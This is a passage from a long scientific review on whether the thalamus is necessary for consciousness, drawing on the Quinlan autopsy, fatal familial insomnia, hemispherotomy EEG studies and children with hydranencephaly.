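Kinney and colleagues considered this objection and argued that most of Quinlan's thalamic damage was direct. The damage was severe, uniform and similar on both sides, and it followed the territories of particular arteries, as expected when blood flow fails. The condition of the mediodorsal nucleus also supports their view. This nucleus connects mainly with the prefrontal cortex and was severely damaged, although the prefrontal cortex had no obvious loss of cells. Retrograde degeneration requires some damage to the cortex or the fibers, and the white matter there was only slightly pale. The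 destruction of the visual cortex may well have caused some of the damage in the lateral geniculate nucleus, but it can't explain the rest of the thalamic damage.

The original lack of oxygen therefore probably damaged Quinlan's thalamus directly. The objection is stronger for head injuries, where torn fibers are common and direct damage to the thalamus is harder to establish.

### When secondary damage might still be the cause

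Even if thalamic damage results from damage elsewhere, it might still be the step that abolishes awareness. Similarly, blood loss can be the cause of death when someone loses a leg, even though the injury caused the bleeding.

*Different diseases, same circuits* (Toker and Monti, 2025) explains Nicholas Schiff's mesocircuit hypothesis as a chain of events. Because the central thalamus connects with so much of the brain, it loses more input than other regions do when damage is scattered. It then excites the frontal cortex and the striatum less. Cells in the striatum need strong excitation to fire, so they stop firing and no longer inhibit the globus pallidus, another part of the basal ganglia. The globus pallidus then inhibits the central thalamus more strongly, reducing its activity further.

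If this is right, some of the central thalamus may be alive but suppressed, and a treatment might restore its activity. Some patients unexpectedly improve when given zolpidem, a sleeping pill. The usual explanation is that zolpidem inhibits the globus pallidus, which then suppresses the thalamus less. Consistent with this, PET scans of patients who respond show renewed activity in the prefrontal cortex. But zolpidem acts on GABA receptors in many regions, so the improvement doesn't prove that the thalamus is responsible.

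### Atrophy in living patients

Lutkenhoff, Chiang and colleagues (2015), in *Thalamic and Extrathalamic Mechanisms of Consciousness after Severe Brain Injury*, looked for similar patterns with MRI. They recruited 143 patients in Cambridge and Liège and could use scans from 115. Of these, 38 were vegetative and 63 were minimally conscious, meaning they showed small, inconsistent but definite signs of awareness. The other 14 had recovered beyond that state. The researchers used software to reconstruct the surface of each deep brain structure and measure where it had shrunk.

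Clinicians had scored each patient on the Coma Recovery Scale–Revised, a standard bedside examination. Patients who did worse on its tests of movement and communication had more atrophy in the front and upper inner parts of the thalamus. Patients who were less aroused had more atrophy in the putamen and globus pallidus, but not in the thalamus. Lutkenhoff and colleagues conclude that the thalamus supports willful behavior, while wakefulness depends mainly on circuits outside it.

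This resembles Kinney's division between awareness and arousal, but willful behavior is only a sign of awareness. Lutkenhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study subjective experience.

A comparison between diagnoses gave less support to the thalamus's role in consciousness. Vegetative patients did not have significantly more atrophy than minimally conscious patients in the thalamus or any other structure measured. If thalamic atrophy were the main reason that patients lose awareness, it should have been worse in those who showed none. The vegetative patients did differ from the 14 patients who had recovered further, but in the putamen, globus pallidus and hippocampus. The wide variation among patients with the same diagnosis could have hidden a difference between the vegetative and minimally conscious groups, but the comparison with the 14 recovered patients found differences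 despite involving fewer patients.

PCI scores, which do not depend on behavior, are also evidence against a role for thalamic atrophy. Toker and Monti report that lower scores accompany atrophy in the globus pallidus but not in the thalamus. This finding also fits poorly with the simplest version of the mesocircuit hypothesis, because a shrunken globus pallidus should inhibit the thalamus less. Toker and Monti suggest that the outer segment of the globus pallidus, which connects directly to the prefrontal cortex, plays a separate role in arousal.

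Neither result rules out the possibility that the thalamus is nearly normal in size but no longer works properly. Lutkenhoff and colleagues also warn against interpreting their scans causally, and note that the part of the thalamus they identified is a known site of secondary degeneration.

### Connections that came back with recovery

Dead thalamic cells do not grow back, so patients who recover from a vegetative state must regain awareness in some other way. *Restoration of thalamocortical connectivity after recovery from persistent vegetative state* (Laureys, Faymonville and colleagues, 2000) used PET scans of blood flow to study functional connectivity between the intralaminar nuclei and the prefrontal and anterior cingulate cortices. This connectivity was abnormal during the vegetative state but not after recovery.

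Recovery does not seem to require a general increase in brain activity. The Liège researchers scanned one patient before and after recovery, and the gray matter's use of glucose rose only from 4.5 to 4.7 milligrams per 100 grams per minute. The largest regional improvements were in parietal association cortex, including the precuneus.

When the same researchers gave 15 vegetative patients strong electrical shocks at the wrist, the thalamus and the primary touch cortex responded in every patient. The relay of touch to the cortex was therefore still working at least partly, which fits the idea that these patients lack a wider exchange of signals and not simply sensory input.

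The restored connectivity that Laureys and colleagues found is better evidence for the thalamus's role in consciousness than an autopsy, because the connectivity changed when awareness returned. But this correlation doesn't show whether the thalamus restored the cortex or a recovering cortex restored the thalamus. *Recovery of cortical effective connectivity and recovery of consciousness in vegetative patients* reports that connections within the cortex, measured by stimulating it with magnetic pulses, can recover too. Nobody has shown that the thalamic connections must recover first.

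### What recent studies have added

The 2025 systematic review *Thalamus and consciousness* collected 346 findings from 167 studies of particular thalamic nuclei. In 284 of the findings, the nucleus had some relationship with consciousness, arousal or wakefulness. The intralaminar nuclei ranked first, and within that group the centromedian and parafascicular nuclei, which the review treats as a unit, ranked highest.

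The ranking depends partly on how often researchers have studied each nucleus, because the review multiplied the share of positive findings by the natural logarithm of the total number of findings. A nucleus with nine positive findings out of ten would score about 2.1, while one with 60 out of 80 would score about 3.3 despite less consistent evidence. The intralaminar nuclei came first partly because they were studied often, but they also had a high proportion of positive findings. Still, counting associations cannot separate causes from effects. If retrograde degeneration affects every study of brain-injured patients, adding up the studies will not remove its effect. In Quinlan's brain, the parafascicular nucleus was the least damaged of the intralaminar nuclei.

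Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal MRI reveals three-tiered pathological co-alterations in prolonged disorders of consciousness*, used diffusion imaging to compare the white matter of 18 vegetative or minimally conscious patients with that of 20 healthy people. The patients had widespread damage, most pronounced in the left anterior corona radiata, part of a fan of fibers that connects the cortex with the thalamus and other deep structures. Patients whose fibers there were in better condition scored higher on the Coma Recovery Scale.

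This kind of damage could disconnect the thalamus from the cortex and cause thalamic cells to die. It also affected the corpus callosum, which joins the two halves of the cortex, so it would have disrupted communication within the cortex too. Wang and colleagues scanned their patients between one and 12 months after injury and looked for changes that occurred together, so their results don't show which damage came first.

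To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to scan patients repeatedly from the first days after injury, before degeneration sets in. They could then compare patients with similar damage to the cortex and white matter but different amounts of early thalamic damage. If those with more thalamic damage were less likely to regain awareness, retrograde degeneration could no longer explain the association.

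### Patients who are aware after all

This evidence also depends on correct diagnosis. Toker and Monti cite estimates that clinicians misdiagnose up to 40 percent of patients when they don't use a sensitive standard examination. About a quarter of behaviorally unresponsive patients show covert awareness. Researchers can detect it by asking patients to perform a mental task, such as imagining a movement, and looking for the matching brain activity. The true share may be higher, because an aware patient could be deaf, confused or too tired to do the task.

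If some of the vegetative patients in these studies were aware, some of the thalamic damage might explain why patients could not respond rather than why they lacked experience. The ventral lateral nucleus, for example, carries signals from the cerebellum to the motor cortex. It was among the worst-affected nuclei in Quinlan's brain, and her cerebellum was severely damaged too.

Kinney and colleagues argue that Quinlan could move well enough to respond if she had understood anything. Her doctors noted that she did not react to threatening gestures or follow things with her eyes, but this is weaker evidence than it seemed, because so much of her visual cortex was destroyed that she may have been largely blind. She also never responded meaningfully to speech or touch, so she was probably unaware of her surroundings. Researchers developed tests for covert awareness only after her death, so her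 doctors could not find out whether she had any experience she could not express.

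## Fatal familial insomnia

Karen Ann Quinlan probably lost most of her thalamus in a single episode without oxygen, and she never communicated again. Fatal familial insomnia, a rare inherited disease, kills thalamic cells over months, and patients can cooperate with tests for part of that time. They could show whether someone who has lost much of the thalamus still has experiences. But the best cell counts come from autopsies, which show the thalamus as it was at death rather than during testing.

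### An inherited prion disease

A prion is a misfolded protein that makes normal copies of the same protein misfold. In fatal familial insomnia, a mutation changes the prion protein at position 178, replacing aspartic acid with asparagine. The mutated gene must also specify methionine at position 129. If it specifies valine there, the mutation causes a form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease instead, according to *An overview of human prion diseases*. One mutated copy of the gene is enough to cause the disease, and each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting it. On average, symptoms begin at age 49 and patients live for another 18 months, although some live for six years.

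The healthy copy of the gene affects the course of the disease. *Fatal familial insomnia* (1999) reports that patients with methionine at position 129 in both copies often die within a year. They have prominent sleep problems from the start, and their brain damage is less widespread than other patients'.

*Fatal Familial Insomnia and Dysautonomia with Selective Degeneration of Thalamic Nuclei* (Lugaresi, Medori and colleagues, 1986) described the first family. A 53-year-old man became less and less able to sleep. He also had dysautonomia, a failure of the body's automatic controls, with fever, heavy sweating, narrowed pupils and sphincter problems. He later entered a dreamlike state, and his speech became slurred. He then developed tremor and sudden muscle jerks, fell into a coma, and died nine months into the illness. Two of his sisters and many relatives over three generations had died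 of a similar disease. In 1992, researchers found the mutation in all four affected members of the family and in 11 of the 29 unaffected members they tested.

### Which thalamic cells die

Lugaresi's team found severe cell loss limited to the anterior and mediodorsal nuclei of the thalamus in the brains of the man and one of his sisters, according to FindZebra's *Fatal Familial Insomnia*. In 2016, Llorens and colleagues reported severe loss in the same nuclei in all eight patients they examined. The entorhinal cortex, which is important for memory, was damaged to varying degrees.

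Cell counts in two other patients showed wider damage. The motor nuclei and the associative nuclei, which serve the association cortex, had lost 90 percent of their neurons, and the intralaminar, reticular and limbic nuclei had lost 60 percent. The first two brains may have had less damage, but a moderate loss is also easier to overlook without counting cells. Havton and colleagues raised this objection about Quinlan's cortex.

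The disease does some of its worst damage to the mediodorsal nucleus and the pulvinar, two higher-order nuclei through which cortical areas can exchange signals. A patient who was conscious after losing both would be strong evidence against the theory that consciousness depends on those routes. The disease is a weaker test of theories about the central thalamus, because about 40 percent of the intralaminar cells remained at death.

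### Lost sleep, acted-out dreams and stupor

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Specific structuro-metabolic pattern of thalamic subnuclei in fatal familial insomnia*, studied five patients at a hospital in Beijing and made full sleep recordings of four. A normal recording shows more than 360 minutes of sleep, 20 to 25 percent of it REM.

| Patient | Months from first symptoms to diagnosis | Minutes asleep | Share of sleep in REM |
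|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 | 0% |
| 3 | 7 | 290 | 9.7% |
| 4 | 6 | 310 | 17.4% |
| 5 | 9 | 309 | 6.5% |

Three of the four patients still slept for about five hours, so "insomnia" describes only part of the problem; the sleep itself is also abnormal. According to *Fatal familial insomnia presenting with agrypnia excitata and very low atonia index*, recordings from patients have shown no spindles or slow-wave sleep, and patients move throughout the night. The missing spindles are unsurprising because the thalamus generates them.

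The thalamic damage in fatal familial insomnia keeps people awake, which is surprising because strokes in the paramedian thalamus make people sleepy. Xie and colleagues suggest that losing the mediodorsal nucleus stops the frontal cortex from controlling the brainstem, which leaves the arousal system overactive. This could also explain the sweating and fast heartbeat that all five patients had. The effects may also differ because the disease leaves more of the central thalamus intact, or because many of the strokes extend into the midbrain. The disease shows that losing most of the cells in several thalamic nuclei does not by itself make a person sleep more.

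Early in the disease, patients become sleepless and inattentive, and begin to act out their dreams. *Familial and sporadic fatal insomnia* (2003) describes them doing this during REM sleep, when the muscles are normally almost paralyzed. MedLink, a clinical reference work, describes "oneiric stupors", episodes in which patients make gestures that seem to belong to a dream. (These differ from the stupor that a stroke can cause.) A patient who makes the motions of combing her hair, and on waking says she dreamed of combing it, was almost certainly having an experience. Her consciousness was disconnected from her surroundings, like that of the volunteers who dreamed under anesthesia.

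Mental tests are hard to interpret because the dreamlike state comes in episodes, so a patient may be unable to answer questions at one moment but able to later. All five of the Beijing patients had rapidly progressive dementia, and four had psychiatric symptoms, such as hallucinations or personality change. Xie and colleagues connect the mediodorsal nucleus with memory and planning, the anterior nuclei with working memory, and the pulvinar with visual attention, so damage to these nuclei could explain poor scores. But sleeping for only 11 minutes a night would also make it hard to concentrate. As in other kinds of dementia, failing a memory test doesn't show that a patient has no experiences.

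Late in the disease, patients spend long periods in a stupor, according to *THαβ Immunological Pathway as Protective Immune Response against Prion Diseases*. Some, like the man in the first family, fall into a coma before they die.

### What PET scans show in the thalamus and cortex

*Cerebral metabolism in fatal familial insomnia* (Cortelli, Perani and colleagues, 1997) reports PET scans of seven patients. All seven had severely reduced metabolism in the thalamus and mildly reduced metabolism in the cingulate cortex. In six, metabolism was also low in parts of the frontal and temporal cortex and in the caudate nucleus.

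The reductions were more widespread in the three patients with valine at position 129 in their healthy copy of the gene. These patients had been ill for an average of 35 months, compared with 8.5 months for the other four. Cortelli and colleagues attribute the wider reductions mainly to the longer illness. This is plausible, but the genetic difference could also have contributed.

When the researchers compared the scans of six patients with their autopsies, they found low metabolism in some regions that had not lost cells. These regions may have been healthy but had lost excitation from the thalamus, or prions may have impaired the cells there without yet killing them. Low metabolism was associated with misfolded prion protein, which favors the second explanation. A cortex that looks nearly normal at autopsy may therefore have been working badly while the patient was alive.

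An earlier study by the same group comes closer to isolating the thalamus. Perani, Cortelli and colleagues (1993), in *[18F]FDG PET in fatal familial insomnia*, scanned four patients, two of whom had only insomnia and dysautonomia. Both had markedly low metabolism in the thalamus, and in one of them it was low only there. The other two patients had several neurological problems and low metabolism across most of the cortex, the basal ganglia and the cerebellum.

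The Beijing scans show a similar contrast between structure and activity. Xie and colleagues found gray matter loss only in the thalamus and a small area of the right temporal lobe, but low metabolism across much of the frontal, parietal and temporal cortex. They could easily have missed moderate shrinkage of the cortex, because they had MRI scans of only four patients and counted a difference only if its probability under chance was below one in 100,000. They measured metabolism relative to the cerebellum, so if the disease had reduced metabolism there too, as it had in two of Perani's patients, the reductions elsewhere were larger than reported.

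### Whether patients stay conscious with most of the thalamus gone

An autopsy doesn't show how many thalamic cells a patient had earlier in the illness, when she was still reporting experiences. If a patient describes a dream to her doctor in March and dies in September, and an autopsy finds that her mediodorsal nucleus has lost 90 percent of its cells, many of those cells may have died after March. The five Beijing patients lived for between four and nine months after diagnosis.

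A rough calculation shows how far the autopsy could overstate the patient's cell loss when she described her dream, eight months into the illness. If cells started dying 13 months before the first symptoms and continued to die at a steady rate until her death 14 months after those symptoms, a nucleus that had lost 90 percent of its cells by the end would have lost about 70 percent at the time of the dream. It would have had three times as many cells then as the autopsy found. The intralaminar nuclei, with a final loss of 60 percent, would still have had more than half their cells. The real rate is unknown and probably not steady, but the autopsy figures are an upper limit on her loss at that time.

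Nobody knows how many intralaminar cells a person needs to be conscious, and the surviving 40 percent may be enough. The disease therefore can't refute the claim that people need some working thalamus, though it makes it hard to believe that they need nearly all of it.

Slow loss also gives the brain time to adjust. *Pre-symptomatic diagnosis in fatal familial insomnia* (2006) followed nine healthy carriers of the mutation for several years, and four of them developed the disease. One of these four had normal results 32 months before symptoms began. At 13 months before, metabolism had fallen in the thalamus and nowhere else, and the carrier's sleep spindles were impaired, but the carrier still had no symptoms. (The study concludes that degeneration begins between 13 and 21 months before symptoms. The 21-month limit comes from a different carrier, who still had normal results then, so for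 this one the loss could have begun earlier.)

Several things could explain why this carrier felt well. A healthy thalamus may have more cells than it needs, so that losing some makes no difference. The surviving thalamic cells may have become more active or formed stronger connections. Or pathways outside the thalamus, such as the one through the basal forebrain, may have taken over its functions. Only the last explanation would suggest that a person could do without the thalamus altogether.

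The brain can compensate for gradual damage, such as that from a tumor growing over years, which limits what we can conclude from slow lesions. If a patient remained conscious after gradually losing the entire thalamus, this would show that a human brain can be conscious without one. It would not show that a healthy brain could stay conscious after losing its thalamus overnight, and sudden strokes suggest that the first days would be harder. But compensation is not a reason to dismiss every patient who stays conscious, because if other structures can take over completely, the thalamus is not strictly necessary for consciousness, however much a healthy brain relies on it.

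Damage outside the thalamus strengthens the argument from conscious patients, since they are aware despite the additional damage, but it weakens the opposite argument, that patients eventually fall into a stupor or coma because they have lost too much of the thalamus. The man in the first family seems to support that argument, since he was in a coma before he died and his autopsy showed cell loss only in thalamic nuclei. But PET scans of other patients suggest that his cortex may have been working badly too. The disease also destroys cells in the inferior olives of the brainstem, although these serve the cerebellum and are unlikely to explain a coma. All five Beijing patients had trouble breathing during sleep, and a lack of oxygen or an infection can make a dying patient comatose whatever the state of the thalamus.

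### What would settle the question

A decisive case would require doctors to examine and scan a patient on the same day. The patient would have to be clearly aware, for instance by holding a conversation or describing a dream on waking. The scan would have to show almost no working tissue anywhere in the thalamus, including the intralaminar nuclei. If the patient then died unexpectedly within days, an autopsy could confirm how many thalamic cells were left. A high PCI score would be further evidence of awareness.

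If the patient showed no awareness, the scan would have to show that the cortex and brainstem were working normally, and the doctors would have to rule out covert awareness. Otherwise the patient's condition could have a cause outside the thalamus.

Ordinary MRI is unlikely to be enough. *Clinical Features and Sleep Analysis of Chinese Patients with Fatal Familial Insomnia* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2017) describes five patients whose MRI scans looked normal, although the two who had PET or blood-flow scans showed reduced activity in the thalamus. PET is also limited, because low metabolism doesn't show how many cells are still alive. In the Beijing study, the tracer needed 30 minutes to reach the brain's cells before a 15-minute scan, which is long enough for a patient to enter and leave a dreamlike episode.

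Perani's patient with low metabolism only in the thalamus is one of the closest cases so far to consciousness without a working thalamus. The patient's only problems were insomnia and dysautonomia, so they were presumably aware. However, a thalamus that uses less glucose is still working to some extent, and the scan did not show how many cells remained.

Xie and colleagues excluded anyone who could not cooperate, so their five Beijing patients could probably follow instructions when they joined the study, despite a damaged thalamus. The researchers didn't test awareness directly, though, and they measured the midline nuclei but not the intralaminar ones.

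Some people develop almost the same disease without the mutation, and their cortex may be healthier. *Toward an early clinical diagnosis of MM2‐type sporadic Creutzfeldt–Jakob disease* describes seven such men who were diagnosed while alive. Scans showed severely reduced metabolism in the thalamus, while the cortex was relatively preserved. According to *Efficient transmission of human prion diseases to a glycan-free prion protein-expressing host*, the cortex in this form typically has little or no spongy degeneration in patients who die within 18 months, and significant degeneration only after two years. A patient in the first year or so would therefore be a good candidate for the decisive examination. However, all seven men developed dementia, so doctors would have to test for awareness before it became severe.

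*Follow-up multimodal changes on PET/MRI in fatal familial insomnia patient* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes changes in one patient's PET and MRI scans from the onset of the disease to its advanced stages. If doctors also recorded what such a patient could do and report on the day of each scan, they could compare the patient's awareness with the condition of the thalamus that day, rather than inferring its earlier condition from an autopsy.

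## Cortex without thalamus and thalamus without cortex

Strokes, injuries and prion disease rarely destroy the whole thalamus while leaving the rest of the brain healthy. Researchers have therefore also cut cortex off from its inputs and recorded its activity. Other evidence comes from animals and children who have almost no cortex but still have the structures beneath it.

### What isolated cortex does

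To make a cortical slab, researchers cut around and beneath a block of cortex in a living animal, severing its nerve connections but sparing its blood supply. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo et al., 2025) explains that slabs settle into slow waves like those of deep sleep, as do slices of cortex in a dish. A small slab is silent for long periods between bursts, as the brain is under very deep anesthesia. A larger slab produces waves continuously, probably because it contains more cells that might happen to fire and set off the others.

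A slab has lost every kind of input, so its slow waves don't show what the thalamus contributes. *The Slow Oscillation in Cortical and Thalamic Networks*, a review, describes two experiments on anesthetized cats that targeted the thalamus specifically. Steriade and colleagues found that the cortex produced the same slow waves without a thalamus. But Lemieux and colleagues found that the waves became less frequent and, in some recordings, almost disappeared. The active part of each wave also contained less fast activity, and cortical cells entered it less synchronously.

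The review attributes the disagreement to timing. Steriade's team recorded two days after destroying the thalamus, while Lemieux's team recorded continuously, starting before the loss. The waves were still less frequent than usual 12 hours after the loss but had returned to their normal rate within 30 hours, so Steriade's team probably recorded after the recovery.

The cortex can evidently make up for part of the loss in little more than a day, but the recovered activity was the slow rhythm of an anesthetized brain. The anesthetic produced slow waves whether or not the cats had a thalamus, so neither experiment shows whether their cortex could have been awake without one.

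### Waking activity in the whisker cortex

Constantinople and Bruno (2011), in *Effects and mechanisms of wakefulness on local cortical networks*, tested this more directly in rats. They recorded the voltage inside single cells of the barrel cortex, which receives touch signals from the whiskers, and kept recording from the same cells as the rats came out of anesthesia. Under anesthesia, the signals reaching each cell repeatedly stopped and started again. When a rat woke, the pauses disappeared and the cell's voltage stayed raised, bringing it closer to firing. This happened in every cell they examined, from layer 2 to layer 6.

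The change still occurred after Constantinople and Bruno eliminated the input from the thalamus. In awake rats, blocking noradrenaline brought the pauses back, but blocking acetylcholine did not. Constantinople and Bruno conclude that arousal switches the cortex into its waking mode through transmitters that act on it directly.

Inactivating the thalamus did, however, suppress the cortex's responses to sensory stimuli, according to Constantinople's thesis, summarized in *Supplementary Video for Subcortical Inputs Governing Cortical Network Activity* (2013). In the barrel cortex, then, the thalamus delivers touch signals, while noradrenaline from the locus coeruleus keeps the cells in the state typical of a waking rat.

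The noradrenaline result seems to conflict with earlier experiments, in which animals that had lost most of the noradrenaline fibers in their cortex were awake as much as before. Those animals had time to adjust, whereas the brain has only minutes to adjust to a drug that blocks noradrenaline. Constantinople and Bruno's rats were also awake during the pauses, so an animal can be awake even when part of its cortex is not in the usual waking mode.

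That last point also limits the finding about the thalamus. A cell in the barrel cortex can stay in its waking mode without thalamic input, but any neighboring areas that still exchanged signals with the thalamus could have helped to excite it, and a whole cortex without a thalamus would lack that source of excitation.

### Children with a disconnected hemisphere

Surgeons perform hemispherotomy on children with severe epilepsy that drugs cannot control. They cut the white matter that joins the diseased cortex to the thalamus, basal ganglia, brainstem and opposite hemisphere, but leave the cortex in the skull with its blood vessels intact. This stops seizures from spreading. The children are conscious afterward and can say how they feel, because the other hemisphere is still connected.

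Colombo and colleagues compared EEGs from before and after surgery in ten children, aged 2 to 11 at the first recording. Surgeons disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven of the children and the temporal, parietal and occipital lobes on one side in the other three. The second recording was 7 to 35 months after the operation. The children were awake, lying on a bed or in a parent's arms, and some of the younger ones watched cartoons. After the researchers removed movement artifacts and epileptic activity, each recording had at least three usable minutes.

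The researchers measured the power of waves slower than two cycles per second. They also calculated the spectral exponent, which describes how steeply power falls as frequency rises. With an exponent of −1, doubling the frequency halves the power, and with −2 it cuts the power to a quarter. A more negative exponent means that slow activity makes up more of the signal. Unlike slow-wave power, the exponent depends little on how much cortex the child has left. It also distinguishes unconsciousness from ketamine dreams.

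| Change after surgery | Disconnected cortex | Matching cortex on the other side |
|---|---|---|
| More slow-wave power | 10 of 10 children | 9 of 10 |
| More negative spectral exponent | 10 of 10 children | 5 of 10 |

On average, only the changes in the disconnected cortex were statistically significant. Colombo and colleagues then compared the exponents with those of 44 children without neurological problems. The connected hemisphere's exponents matched those of the children when awake, while the disconnected cortex's fell between those of the two deeper stages of non-REM sleep. The disconnected cortex had already been slightly slow before surgery, but only about as slow as in the lightest sleep.

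The match with sleep was imperfect. The disconnected cortex produced no sleep spindles, as expected without a thalamus. Its slow waves were smaller and lasted longer than those of deep sleep. The researchers suggest that the thalamus normally helps distant parts of the cortex start and stop firing together, so their waves add up.

### Islands of awareness

In 2020, Tim Bayne, Anil Seth and Marcello Massimini raised the possibility that cortex in this condition is an "island of awareness", which has experiences, perhaps like dreams, but can neither receive input from the outside world nor affect it. (All three later worked on Colombo's study.) If such islands exist, a person's cortex can support experience without a thalamus, though nobody else would notice it.

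Two fMRI studies did not settle whether a disconnected hemisphere is conscious. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* (Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues, 2020) found that networks within the disconnected hemisphere were still active together. According to Colombo and colleagues, that study covered two children, and a computer classified the activity as most like that of minimally conscious patients. A larger study found that the default mode network also survived and took this as a possible sign of an island of awareness. But the same network can survive in coma, anesthesia and deep sleep, and it can break down during vivid psychedelic experiences, so its presence is weak evidence that the cortex is having any experience.

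The EEG evidence suggests that the disconnected cortex experiences little or nothing, but it is far from conclusive, because sleepers sometimes have experiences in deep sleep. In a survey that Colombo and colleagues cite, about 70 percent of reports from the deepest stage described no experience, so up to 30 percent described some. Some people with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, are awake and conscious despite large slow waves in their EEG.

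Colombo and colleagues reply that the kind of slow wave matters. Sleepers who report dreams tend to have had large, steep waves followed by fast activity. These waves probably reflect arousing signals from the brainstem and thalamus. Sleepers who report nothing tend to have had small, shallow waves that arise within the cortex, and the waves in the disconnected hemisphere look more like these. However, cortex without a thalamus might produce only small, shallow waves whether or not it supported experience. The link between wave type and dreaming was found in people whose thalamus was connected to the cortex, and nobody knows whether it holds without that connection.

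Scalp electrodes can also miss activity in a small area. In one patient with a disconnected piece of frontal lobe, electrodes inside the brain recorded long silences broken by bursts of activity, which suggests an even deeper loss of function than the scalp EEG did. Colombo and colleagues propose testing disconnected cortex with magnetic pulses, as in PCI. Only a high score would be easy to interpret, since a low one might merely reflect the missing thalamus.

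### What the surgery cannot separate

Hemispherotomy removes the cortex's input from both the thalamus and the brainstem, including the noradrenaline fibers that seem to keep rat cortex in its waking mode. Any of these losses, or several in combination, could have caused the slow waves, so we can't conclude from them that input from the thalamus was keeping the cortex awake.

Lost connections between the hemispheres are a less likely explanation for the slowing in the disconnected cortex, because the healthy hemisphere lost them too and did not slow significantly. Colombo and colleagues infer that the disconnected cortex slowed mainly because it had lost input from below the cortex. Slow waves did increase modestly on the healthy side in nine of the ten children, so losing cortical connections may have had a small effect.

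Comparing hemispherotomy with earlier experiments helps to narrow the cause further.

| Preparation | Thalamic input | Brainstem input | Cortical activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats with a cut through the midbrain | Intact | Cut | Slow waves; waking rhythms returned in some within a month |
| Children after hemispherotomy | Cut | Cut | Slow waves up to 35 months later |
| Fuller's rats | Almost none | Intact | Largely normal waking EEG |
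| Constantinople and Bruno's rats | Eliminated in the barrel cortex | Intact | Waking pattern |

Slow waves appeared after the loss of brainstem input, whether or not the thalamus was connected, but not after the loss of thalamic input alone. This suggests that the children's cortex slowed mainly because it lacked arousing signals that can bypass the thalamus.

The cats' recovery complicates this conclusion. Their cortex regained waking rhythms after losing its brainstem input. The children's cortex had also lost its thalamic input, and it had not regained these rhythms in almost three years. The thalamus may have enabled the cats to recover, but their cortex had also kept its connections with the basal forebrain and hypothalamus, and either could explain the difference. The children's cortex was also diseased, and cats and children may simply differ.

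### Children born with almost no cortex

In 2007 the neuroscientist Björn Merker argued that the cortex is unnecessary for consciousness. His main evidence was hydranencephaly, a condition in which most of the cerebral hemispheres are destroyed before birth, usually because their blood supply fails, and replaced by fluid. The brainstem and varying amounts of the thalamus survive. Merker followed an online group for families of children with the condition and spent a week with five of the children, aged ten months to five years.

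The children Merker described were awake and often alert. They smiled and laughed when pleased, fussed and arched their backs when displeased, and responded differently to familiar people and favorite tunes. Some also had absence seizures, during which their parents could tell they had become unreachable. Merker reasoned that if consciousness can lapse in a child with almost no cortex, the child must have been conscious beforehand.

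Merker combined these observations with experiments on animals. The review *A Layered Control Architecture of Sleep and Arousal* reports that dogs, rats, cats and mice can still wake after researchers remove the cortex. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth also play, mate and care for their young. Merker proposed that the upper brainstem and nearby structures combine information about an animal's needs, the objects around it and its possible actions, and that this is enough for a simple form of consciousness. In his view, the cortex adds much of the detail.

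Critics replied that hydranencephaly often spares some cortex, particularly toward the back of the brain. Even a damaged remnant might support experience, especially if it had developed along with the injury. Merker pointed out that the children usually hear better than they see, although the surviving cortex is more often visual than auditory. If the remnants explained what the children could do, we would expect them to see better than they hear. That is a good answer for hearing, but a remnant might still contribute to consciousness in some more general way.

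The behavior can also be interpreted in more than one way, since the brainstem can produce smiles and cries without the cortex. But a child who smiles at her mother's voice and not at a stranger's gives much stronger evidence of consciousness than Karen Ann Quinlan's unvarying grimaces did, and would probably count as at least minimally conscious by the usual bedside standards. Loving parents may see recognition where there is none, so it would help to film the children and have people judge their reactions without knowing who was in the room. Even then, a skeptic could say that the brainstem had learned to tell the voices apart without any conscious experience.

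### Why this is not a thalamus working alone

These cases are less useful for judging the thalamus than they appear, because a thalamus without a cortex tends to undergo retrograde degeneration, as it did in the cats that lost their cortex and striatum.

The thalamus's characteristic rhythms may also depend on the cortex. In normal cats, slow waves and spindles appear both in the cortex and in the region containing the thalamus and hypothalamus. *Telencephalic and rhombencephalic sleep in the cat* reports that, in four-hour recordings made a week after surgery, cats without a cortex still had REM sleep but lacked the phase of slow waves and spindles. *EEG and behavioral studies of chronic cats* also mentions a near absence of non-REM sleep in such animals. Either the thalamus needs signals from the cortex to produce this phase, or it was already degenerating.

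Merker's argument therefore challenges theories that require an exchange between the thalamus and cortex, since these children lack most of their cortex and their thalamus is probably impaired. If they are conscious, at least a simple kind of experience does not require such an exchange. Their cases do not show that the thalamus itself is unnecessary, because some of it usually survives. They also do not show what happens when an adult loses either structure. A brain that develops without a cortex may come to use its brainstem in ways that an ordinary brain does not.

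More recent subcortical theories rely less on hydranencephaly. Sal-Sarria, Solms and Turnbull (*When does consciousness arise?*, 2026) define consciousness as the capacity to feel and hold that its minimal machinery lies in the upper brainstem. In their account, the reticular activating system supplies arousal, while the periaqueductal gray, a column of cells around the fluid channel in the midbrain, makes experience pleasant or unpleasant. The thalamus receives signals from both but is not part of this minimum. Sal-Sarria and colleagues suggest that a fetus might have simple feelings in the last three months of pregnancy, when these brainstem structures have matured but the cortex has not.

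Sal-Sarria and colleagues cite experiments in several species of mammal in which extensive damage to the periaqueductal gray abolished almost every behavioral sign of consciousness. More limited damage left animals awake but with a blank stare and no emotional expression. This is evidence that the region is necessary for emotional behavior, and perhaps for feeling. But the animals still had a cortex and thalamus, so the experiments do not show that the region could produce feeling without them. Evidence for that has to come from animals and children without a cortex, and the same disputes about residual tissue and behavior apply to those cases.

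### The missing preparation

The most useful brain to study would be an adult's, with a healthy cortex, no thalamus, and every other source of arousal intact. The brainstem, hypothalamus and basal forebrain would still supply the cortex with noradrenaline, acetylcholine and other transmitters, and cortical areas could still signal to one another directly. Researchers would wait several weeks for the brain to recover from the sudden loss, then look for waking rhythms and signs of experience.

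Fuller's rats came close to having a cortex without a thalamus, but they could not describe any experience. A person in that condition might be able to, because the cortex sends fibers directly to the brainstem and spinal cord. But the person would not hear spoken questions, since signals from the ears reach the cortex through the thalamus. Researchers might have to ask questions by stimulating the cortex itself, using a code the person had learned before losing the thalamus.

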